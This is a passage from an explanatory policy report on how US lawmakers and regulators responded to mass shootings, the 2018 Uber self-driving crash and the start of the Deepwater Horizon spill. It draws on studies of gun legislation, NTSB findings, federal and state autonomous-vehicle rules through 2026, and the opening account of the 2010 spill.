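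Some measures avoid the dispute almost entirely. In August 2026 NIH proposed a new safety policy for the institutions it supports, arguing that science is changing and oversight needs to keep up with new risks (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, but the draft would cover all biohazards, including unaltered natural pathogens. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or possible laboratory infection, and any release that could endanger the community, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). These reports would help supply the missing accident data, and they would be useful whether the next dangerous virus in a laboratory was natural or altered. Public comments closed on October 19, and in late November NIH was still considering the draft.

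## Party control and gun laws after mass shootings

Within days of a mass shooting, police usually know who fired, with what gun and how the shooter got it, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still in doubt. The disagreement after a shooting is about the remedy. Democrats mostly want to make guns harder to get, while many Republicans want more law-abiding people to carry them, so a shooting can lead to either stricter or looser gun laws.

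### What states did after shootings

States write most US gun law. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected all 50 states' gun legislation from 1990 to 2014, a total of 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws. They counted shootings that had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime and that killed at least four people besides the shooter, including at least three who were not the shooter's relatives or partners. The study covered 169 such shootings, which caused about 0.13% of US gun deaths.

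The researchers compared each state before and after a shooting with the other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. As a made-up example, suppose a state's gun bills rise from 20 to 26 in the year after a shooting, or by 30%, while bills elsewhere rise by 13%. The method credits the shooting with the difference:

1.30 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 1.15, or a 15% increase.

The comparison assumes that, without the shooting, the state's gun laws would have followed the same trend as those in other states. This is plausible because the timing of a shooting is close to random. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy measures the researchers checked, only unemployment predicted where shootings happened.

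Mass shootings draw state legislators' attention to gun policy. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by an estimated 15%, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Deadlier shootings led to more bills. By a rough estimate, 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

The laws that followed depended on which party controlled the legislature.

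| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | about double | no significant change |
| Laws tightening restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

To classify the laws, the researchers hired eight people who did not know the study's purpose. Two of them read a summary of each law, and the analysis used only the laws that both readers placed in the same category. These were 872 laws that tightened restrictions and 312 that loosened them. States tightened gun laws far more often than they loosened them over the whole period, but only loosening increased measurably after a shooting.

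The doubling starts from a low base, since the average state passed a law loosening gun restrictions about once every four years. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly a third more such laws to nearly four times as many.

Republican legislators often argue that armed citizens can stop a gunman. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, Texas expanded a program that trains teachers to carry weapons. Luca and colleagues also suggest that Republican voters were more likely than Democratic ones to write letters, give money or otherwise act on the gun issue, which gave Republican legislators more reason to use the attention that followed a shooting.

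### What the null result leaves open

For Democratic legislatures, the study's best estimate of the effect of mass shootings on the number of laws tightening gun control is close to zero. But the data are compatible with anything from 24% fewer such laws to 33% more, so the study does not show that shootings have no effect. The range is wide partly because the two readers disagreed about 48% of all laws, which this analysis therefore excluded.

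The method also misses national responses. New York passed a strict gun law in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The comparison does not count this law as an effect of the shooting. Because New York is one of the comparison states, its law also makes Connecticut's response look smaller.

The number of laws tightening gun rules did rise under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people. This result is fragile because it comes from only 11 cases, but those are the shootings most people have in mind when they ask why nothing changes. A count of laws also gives the same weight to a ban on a whole class of rifles and a slightly longer sentence for a minor offense.

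The data end in 2014, and the gun-control movement has since become richer and better organized. The Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, counted 179 new gun-control measures in more than a dozen states in the years after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened controls and 14 that loosened them. These counts have no comparison group, so they don't show how many of the laws would have passed anyway.

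### Whether legislators change their votes

A legislature can change course because its members change their minds or because the majority brings different bills to a vote. In *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, Chen, Kappelman and Thompson (2025) looked for changes of mind in the votes of 264 California legislators around 11 shootings. There was no clear effect in California or in an extension to five more states.

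Chen and Kappelman (2026) then expanded the study to all 50 states under the same title. They used the Giffords Law Center's ratings of 15,299 bills to score 14,585 legislators on their gun votes between 2011 and 2022. Fifty-three mass shootings occurred in the districts of 90 of these legislators who served long enough before and after to be compared with colleagues whose districts had none.

The average change was close to zero. The margin of error rules out shifts larger than about a fifth of the typical spread between legislators, so this null result is much more informative than the one on tightening laws. The researchers also found no effect among Democrats or Republicans separately, or when they looked only at school shootings or the deadliest attacks. Districts also did not replace their legislators with people who voted differently.

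The voting score of John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Sandy Hook, moved sharply toward gun control, but the shooting there may not be the reason. He helped negotiate Connecticut's gun law after the shooting, but most of the move appears in his score for 2012, and the shooting happened on December 14 of that year. Shifts as large were also common among legislators with no shooting in their districts.

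The study measures only votes, so it would miss a legislator who drafted a bill or quietly stopped one. It would also miss any effect a shooting had equally on all of a state's legislators, because many of the comparison legislators came from the same state. Even so, it helps explain the pattern in state laws. If few legislators switch sides, a shooting mainly gives the majority a chance to pass more of what it already wanted.

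Party pressure is one likely reason. A California Republican told the researchers that party leaders had threatened to make any tweet about gun control cost $1 million in the next election. The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they found the legislator posted nothing about a gun policy proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

### Public opinion near a shooting

Legislators might not change their positions on gun laws after a mass shooting because their voters don't change theirs. The evidence on voters is disputed, and two pairs of political scientists reached different conclusions from the same survey.

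*Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2019) found that people who lived closer to a mass shooting were more likely to support stricter gun laws, whichever party they favored. It found a similar effect in a survey that questioned the same people more than once.

David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalyzed a repeated survey and found that living near a mass shooting had an average effect near zero on support for gun control, because Democrats became more supportive and Republicans became less supportive. In Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019), Schaffner attributes this split to the intense debate that follows each shooting, in which people mostly follow their own party's politicians.

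Newman and Hartman replied in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019) that the reanalysis had wrongly counted many people as newly exposed. Of the 2,592 people it treated as exposed, 70% had already lived within 100 miles of another mass shooting in the previous ten years. If the first shooting changes people's minds most, a second one will appear to have little effect. When they excluded people who had an earlier exposure in the past five years, living near a shooting raised the odds of a more supportive answer by 27% in one model and 41% in another.

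Their correction is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff. When they excluded ten years of earlier exposure in the first model, the increase shrank to 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The stricter cutoff only reduced the newly exposed group from about 930 people to 775, so the smaller sample doesn't obviously explain the drop. Polarization near shootings is plausible but not established. Newman and Hartman note that national support for gun control jumped after the Columbine and Sandy Hook school shootings and soon fell back, much as Anthony Downs's attention cycle predicts.

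### Why 92% support does not produce a law

In a 2022 Gallup poll that Chen and Kappelman cite, 92% of adults, including 90% of Republicans, favored background checks for all gun sales. Federal law requires licensed dealers to run these checks but generally not private sellers, and Congress has never extended the requirement to all sales.

A poll counts every opinion equally, but a legislator has to worry about the people whose vote depends on the issue. Suppose that 90% of voters support a bill and 10% oppose it, and that 2% of the supporters and 30% of the opponents would vote against a legislator over it. The legislator then risks losing

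- 0.90 × 2% = 1.8% of voters by opposing the bill
- 0.10 × 30% = 3.0% of voters by supporting it.

These figures are invented, but they show how a small minority can outweigh an overwhelming majority. Opponents of gun control are also better organized, which adds to their influence. Luca and colleagues cite research from 2006 that found gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA).

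Primary elections also work against new gun laws. Few members of Congress represent competitive districts, and Schaffner argues that many therefore worry more about primary voters than about the public at large. In the Senate, a gun bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Poliquin noted in The Conversation in 2021 that this meant at least ten Republican votes, many of them from senators whose voters opposed gun control. At that time, none of the 30 states with Republican legislatures had an assault weapons ban, although national polls showed majority support for one.

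Public support can also shrink when a general idea becomes a specific law. In 2016, voters in Maine rejected a ballot measure to require background checks on most private gun sales, and voters in Nevada approved a similar one by less than a percentage point. Polls probably overstate how many people want a particular bill, so politicians' timidity only partly explains why such bills fail.

### Federal action from Sandy Hook to 2026

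Four months after Sandy Hook, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican. It would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and online. The amendment failed on April 17, 2013, by a vote of 54 to 46, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents pointed out that the Sandy Hook gunman had used weapons his mother bought legally, so the amendment would not have stopped him. If it had passed the Senate, it would have gone to a Republican-controlled House.

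In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people using rifles fitted with bump stocks, which use a gun's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Congress left the problem to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which banned the devices in December 2018, under President Trump, by classifying them as machine guns. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in June 2024, ruling 6 to 3 that bump stocks did not meet Congress's definition of a machine gun. Congress could have changed that definition, but four days later one Republican senator blocked an attempt to do so by unanimous consent. ATF has since revised its own machine-gun definition in response to a Supreme Court decision.

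Congress finally passed a significant gun law in 2022. In May of that year, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and ten days later another killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which President Biden signed on June 25. The act added checks for gun buyers under 21 and extended a ban on gun ownership to more people convicted of domestic violence. It also made gun trafficking and straw purchasing (buying a gun on behalf of someone else) specific federal crimes, as the Center for American Progress notes. It did not require checks on all private sales or ban any type of gun.

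The sponsors won Republican votes partly by letting states choose how to use crisis-intervention money. States could spend it on "red flag" laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from dangerous people, or on programs such as mental health courts. The office of Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican and one of the act's main negotiators, has defended this arrangement by stressing that states with red flag laws had to strengthen due process to get the money.

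The statute was still in force in late 2026, but other officials had weakened some of the measures based on it. The act widened the definition of a gun dealer, who needs a license and must run background checks, to cover people who sell guns "to predominantly earn a profit". A 2024 ATF rule listed signs that a seller met the definition, such as reselling guns within 30 days of buying them. According to Legis1, the Justice Department expected the change to require 23,006 more sellers to get licenses.

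The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), objected that under the rule a single sale, or even an offer, could make a private owner an unlicensed dealer. It reports that a Texas court issued a final judgment against the rule on June 12, 2026. ATF had already proposed in May to remove the rule's added definitions. In *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, ATF says that repeal does not change the scope of the law, because the ban on unlicensed dealing comes from the statute. ATF adds in *Revising Regulations Defining "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* that the rule had not affected license applications as expected. But Legis1 reports that supporters and critics of the repeal agree it will make buying a gun without a background check easier.

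The act's funding has also been vulnerable to cuts. The act provided $250 million over five years, through fiscal year 2026, for community programs aimed at preventing shootings, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Unpacking the President's 2026 Budget*. *Trump Administration Actions on Gun Violence So Far*, a list compiled by the gun-control group Everytown, says the Justice Department moved in April 2025 to end nearly $169 million in grants for such work. NRA-ILA's *Trump Administration Cuts Off Funding Spigot to More Gun Control Groups* (2025) welcomed the cuts to gun violence programs and said the 2022 act had set up most of those programs.

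Repealing the act itself has been harder. A House Republican introduced a bill in November 2025 to remove its firearm provisions, but Congress.wiki's *Second Amendment Restoration Act of 2025* shows no progress since its introduction. One part of the act was still taking effect in 2026. In October the FBI issued a rule letting gun dealers run federal background checks on their own employees. *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the checks are voluntary and that the industry's trade association had long wanted them.

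### Florida after Parkland and Australia after Port Arthur

Florida is the clearest exception to the pattern in Republican states. On February 14, 2018, a 19-year-old killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland with a rifle he had bought legally. Republicans controlled both chambers of the legislature, and just over three weeks later Governor Rick Scott, also a Republican, signed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21. The law also extended the waiting period for gun purchases to rifles and shotguns, banned bump stocks and created a red flag procedure.

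Florida's legislature was already in session when the shooting happened, and surviving students went to the state capital to lobby it. The bill also offered something to each side, because it tightened gun laws but let some school employees carry guns. In 2019 Florida extended this permission to classroom teachers. The readers in the Luca study would probably have labeled the 2018 law "both tightening and loosening", a category the study left out of its counts of tightening and loosening laws. Florida's House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to lower the age limit back to 18, but the state Senate did not pass those bills.

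Australia went much further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, on April 28, 1996. Twelve days later, the federal, state and territory governments reached the National Firearms Agreement. It banned most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, required all owners to register their guns and give a good reason for having them, and led to a buyback of about 650,000 weapons.

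Australia's institutions made gun reform easier. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister normally has a majority in the lower house, and Australian parties expect their members to vote together. Voting is compulsory, and parties do not choose candidates in US-style public primaries, so a small group of committed voters has less leverage. Australia's constitution contains no right to bear arms. But Prime Minister John Howard could not impose the agreement himself, because the states controlled gun law and each had to pass its own legislation. Howard had won a large majority the month before the shooting, led the more conservative side of politics and had the opposition's support on guns.

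Fewer veto points would not necessarily have brought the United States stricter gun laws. In December 2017, two months after the Las Vegas shooting, the House voted 231 to 198 to make every state honor concealed-carry permits from other states. The bill died in the Senate, where it had little chance of reaching 60 votes. In 2025, Congress ended a long-standing $200 federal tax on silencers and short-barreled rifles through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

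### The case against more gun restrictions

Many Americans think new restrictions are the wrong response to a mass shooting, so they do not see a lack of new restrictions as a failure. More than half of gun deaths are suicides and only a tiny fraction occur in mass shootings, so laws written in response to mass shootings may do little about most of the harm. Many shooters passed a background check or used someone else's legally bought gun. Restrictions also burden millions of owners who will never hurt anyone, and the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects an individual right to own a gun. People who believe that armed citizens save lives would count a law letting teachers carry guns as a safety reform.

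The strongest part of this argument is that a law should address what went wrong. The Manchin–Toomey amendment would not have prevented Sandy Hook, although its supporters could reply that it might have prevented some of the far more numerous ordinary shootings. Luca and colleagues reported in separate research that waiting periods for handguns reduce gun deaths, but they leave open whether the laws passed after mass shootings are appropriate responses. Their count shows the direction of policy change, but judging whether it was the right one requires other evidence.

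Sometimes the parties agree on what went wrong. In November 2017, a former airman killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. He had passed background checks because the Air Force never reported his domestic violence conviction to the FBI. Less than five months later, Congress passed a law pressing federal agencies and states to submit such records. Its sponsors included Cornyn and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, who later negotiated the 2022 act together.

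## State and federal authority over self-driving cars after the 2018 Uber death

Self-driving cars divided the parties less than guns did, and in September 2017 the House passed a bill on them by voice vote with bipartisan support. Six months later a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Congress later received a second-by-second account of what went wrong, but by mid-November 2026 it had not passed a law setting safety rules for self-driving vehicles.

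### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the crash. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was traveling at about 44 mph on a lit road while Herzberg pushed a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors, including radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), detected her from about 350 feet away. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

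| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
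| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

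When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, although harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

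The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation is probably optimistic. But engineers fixed both conflicts within nine months of the crash, so Uber could have kept the safeguard.

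The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to prevent this kind of accident. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

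### Uber's lapses and Arizona's light rules

Uber had once put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record problems. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. People who supervise a machine that almost always works tend to stop watching it closely, a problem known as automation complacency.

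Uber had evidence of this problem. The company filmed its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others. But managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

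Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order let them test without applying to the state. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies whose cars had nobody inside. Uber's cars always had an operator, so the company filed nothing. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died. Twenty months later, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

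The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the state transportation department's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

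Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The prosecution had some justification, since Arizona law already prohibited watching video while driving. But no law required Uber to keep a second operator, check its cameras or show anyone a safety plan. Investigators had found this gap in the rules as well as the breach, but a prosecution could deal only with the breach.

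### Six recommendations and few obligations

The board's recommendations had four recipients. The most important was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards.

| Recipient | What the board recommended |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies that test self-driving systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports continually, including the plans for keeping operators attentive |
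| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before the state grants a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two requirements |
| Uber | Finish building a formal safety management system |

None of this advice was binding. In December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent letters to four recipients, including Arizona, Uber and the motor vehicle association, urging them to act and asking them to reply within 90 days.

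Uber had already made large changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018, with two people in each car, a speed limit of 25 mph and a camera system that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. It expected to finish its safety management system by 2024, but in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit. Arizona wrote much of its executive policy into a statute in 2021 without adopting the expert review that the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended.

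Pennsylvania responded more quickly. State officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. Under the guidance, a company testing above 25 mph would need either a second person in the front or extra training for a lone operator. The guidance was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for permits under it.

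NHTSA, the federal regulator, had made self-assessments voluntary from the start. By November 2019 only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The two groups may not fully overlap, so these figures do not give an exact filing rate, but many developers had clearly not filed. Uber filed its report almost eight months after the crash. The reports varied widely in detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. Its guidance only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring operators' attention was "reasonable and appropriate".

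Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticized NHTSA for relying on advice that companies could ignore. NHTSA feared that early rules would hold back a technology that might eventually save many lives, and it left the self-assessments voluntary.

### Why the federal bills stalled

Congress was considering two bills when Herzberg died. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017. Both were written largely to help companies put self-driving cars on the road. Existing law let NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from safety standards, which could allow a company to build cars without steering wheels, for example. The House bill would have raised that limit in steps to 100,000, and the Senate bill to 80,000.

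Both bills would also have made companies submit safety reports to NHTSA, which was part of what the NTSB later recommended. But neither would have let the agency delay testing or sales until it had reviewed a report, so a company with a poor plan could have gone ahead.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, caused much of the trouble. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles, while states regulate drivers. When software drives the vehicle, either could claim authority over how it drives. Under existing law, a federal vehicle standard displaces a different state standard on the same subject, but NHTSA had no standard for driving software, so states could write their own. The bills would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving systems before any federal standard existed. Opponents feared that this would leave nobody in charge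 for years.

Manufacturers also argued, reasonably, that a car that had to meet 50 different design rules might be impossible to sell nationally, and that a state with little expertise could write a bad rule. The disagreement was hard to settle because each group could tolerate the existing situation.

| Group | What it wanted from a federal law | What it kept if no law passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | One national rule and more exemptions | Freedom to test in lenient states such as Arizona |
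| States and cities | Power to act until federal standards were ready | The states' existing powers |
| Safety groups | Binding federal performance standards | A chance to win a stronger bill later |
| Trial lawyers | A guarantee that injured people could sue in court | Existing rights to sue |

The lawyers' main concern was forced arbitration. Accepting a ride-hailing app's terms may commit a passenger to taking disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Opponents wanted the law to prevent this for people hurt by self-driving cars.

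The bill's sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, but objections from Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and several colleagues delayed it. Five of these senators set out their concerns about safety and preemption in a letter dated March 14, 2018, four days before the crash. The sponsors then cited Herzberg's death as evidence that a federal law was needed, while critics said it showed that the cars were not ready. In December 2018 the sponsors failed to get a revised version into a year-end spending package, and the bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

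The NTSB published its findings more than ten months after the bill lapsed. Senators therefore had no official account of what caused the crash while they could still amend the bill, and acting on the findings would have required a new one. An earlier report might not have saved the bill, though, since the board's recommendations did not address preemption or arbitration.

The crash may have made a law less likely in the short term, because it gave critics a stronger reason to resist the AV START Act, which favored deployment. Whether that counts as a failure of safety reform depends on what would have replaced the bill. The act would have required reports, but it would also have allowed many more exempt cars and weakened state powers, so a safety advocate could reasonably have preferred no law.

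### Crash reports and the suspension of Cruise

In June 2021, without new legislation from Congress, NHTSA used its existing investigative powers to order companies to report crashes. The order covered self-driving cars and ordinary cars with systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Unlike the self-assessments, these reports were mandatory, and companies had to report serious crashes within one day or risk fines. But the agency learned of dangers from these reports only after a crash.

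NHTSA could also change the order quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones, including self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. The administration said this would remove unnecessary paperwork. This partial rollback kept the core duty to report. The order was still in force in June 2026, when the law firm Holland & Knight described it in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

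California regulators had a much faster remedy through the state's permit system. The state had adopted rules for testing with an operator in 2014 and expanded them to driverless cars in 2018. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

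On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

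California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, without passing a new law. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise also recalled 950 cars in November 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. The federal reporting order let NHTSA punish an incomplete report, while the state permits let California take away the company's permission to drive.

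However, a state regulator can be more permissive than the people it serves. Two months before the accident, another California agency had let Cruise and its rival Waymo expand paid rides in San Francisco over the city's objections. State law left the city little power to refuse, and states fear that Congress will limit their own power in the same way.

### The bills of 2026

In early 2026 a House subcommittee advanced a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. It would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles and require a "safety case", a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Preemption was again in dispute. By June, according to Peters and colleagues, the parties on the Energy and Commerce Committee had not agreed on the bill, though the committee's leaders still hoped to add it to a larger transportation package.

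That package was the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, bridges and transit. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 on May 22. The bill would create the first federal framework for self-driving trucks and buses. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that these vehicles are at least as safe as ones with human drivers. Vehicles carrying certain hazardous materials or mainly children would need a person aboard. Remote drivers would need proper licenses, and their monitoring time would count toward legal limits on driving hours.

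Compromise was easier on trucking because federal law already preempts many state rules on commercial vehicle safety. The bill would confirm that this preemption also covers self-driving trucks, so states would lose less authority than under the SELF DRIVE Act. But the lopsided vote is weak evidence of support for the trucking rules, since members were also voting on hundreds of billions of dollars for their districts.

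Attaching the rules to a transportation package also tied them to its timetable. Congress has never renewed the main transportation programs on schedule, as Wilson (2026) notes in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*. This time it extended the existing law to December 11, 2026, by votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

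Democrats won the House in November. Public transit advocates asked the party to abandon the package, partly because they believed it would let companies deploy untested vehicles too quickly. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, replied that there was no time to start from scratch, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. As of mid-November, the package had passed only in committee, and the SELF DRIVE Act had not become law either. Larsen's answer suggests that much of the package would return if the two bills lapse in January 2027.

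*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that states were writing rules for self-driving trucks in August, amid public wariness and lawsuits. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing federal safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road. If the administration completes them, an agency could issue binding national rules before Congress passes a statute.

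### Whether delay avoided bad rules

Opponents of early regulation can point to a good safety record. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless fleet, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, its cars had an estimated 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Later company figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed a similar advantage.

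Waymo's own researchers produced these estimates, but they relied largely on crashes that the company had to report under the federal order. The best evidence that self-driving cars did well without a statute therefore depends on mandatory crash reporting.

The record is still too short to settle whether the cars prevent deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles, so the number to expect over 127 million miles of average driving is

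1.27 × 1.26 ≈ 1.6 deaths.

So few crashes are expected that one more or one fewer would greatly change the comparison. Injury crashes are more common, so that part of Waymo's case is much stronger.

Crash rates also don't measure some of the problems these cars cause. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Traffic jams on July 4, 2026, and malfunctions during a power outage brought further scrutiny in San Francisco, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to keep self-driving vehicles from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

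Waymo's figures cover a mature system, so they are weak evidence about the safety of a new company's first tests. Herzberg died during a test of an unfinished system. The figures also do not show that regulation would have slowed Waymo down. The company first offered driverless rides to the public in lightly regulated Arizona, but it built one of its largest services under California's permits.

Some early rules did have flaws. California required companies to report every year how often their software handed control to a human or a human took over. Critics warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the software continue when it should stop. If Congress had written such a measure into federal law in 2018, it might have rewarded dangerous behavior for years.

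This objection is much weaker against the NTSB's recommendations, which didn't prescribe any sensor, software or score. The board wanted companies to explain how they would manage known risks, and someone to check the answers. When Pennsylvania did this, all six applicants had to supply more information before receiving a permit.

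## Deepwater Horizon and safety rules without a new statute

NHTSA left its safety reports voluntary after the Uber crash, but the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, used its existing powers to act after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill. It suspended deepwater drilling within weeks and issued binding safety rules within six months. Congress passed no law on drilling safety, so the spill is a good test of what a regulator can do alone and how long the results last.

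### What failed on April 20, 2010

BP was using the Deepwater Horizon rig to finish an exploratory well called Macondo, under about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas. The crew misread the pressure test that should have revealed the leak, and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers.

The last defense was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams on the seabed. Some rams close around the drill pipe, while a blind shear ram cuts through the pipe and seals the well. The Macondo well's only blind shear ram failed because the pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades.

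Oil flowed for 87 days. The official estimate was 4.9 million barrels, or about 206 million gallons, of which responders captured roughly 17% at the wellhead (Hagerty, *Offshore Drilling Safety*, 2014). A federal judge later put the amount that reached the Gulf at 134 million gallons, about 12 times the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

### How the spill bills died

Members of Congress introduced 101 bills related to the spill before the end of 2010 and enacted none, according to a newspaper count cited by the Center for American Progress (2011), a liberal think tank. The count omits a short June 2010 law that let the Coast Guard draw more money from a cleanup fund, but no bill to prevent another spill became law.

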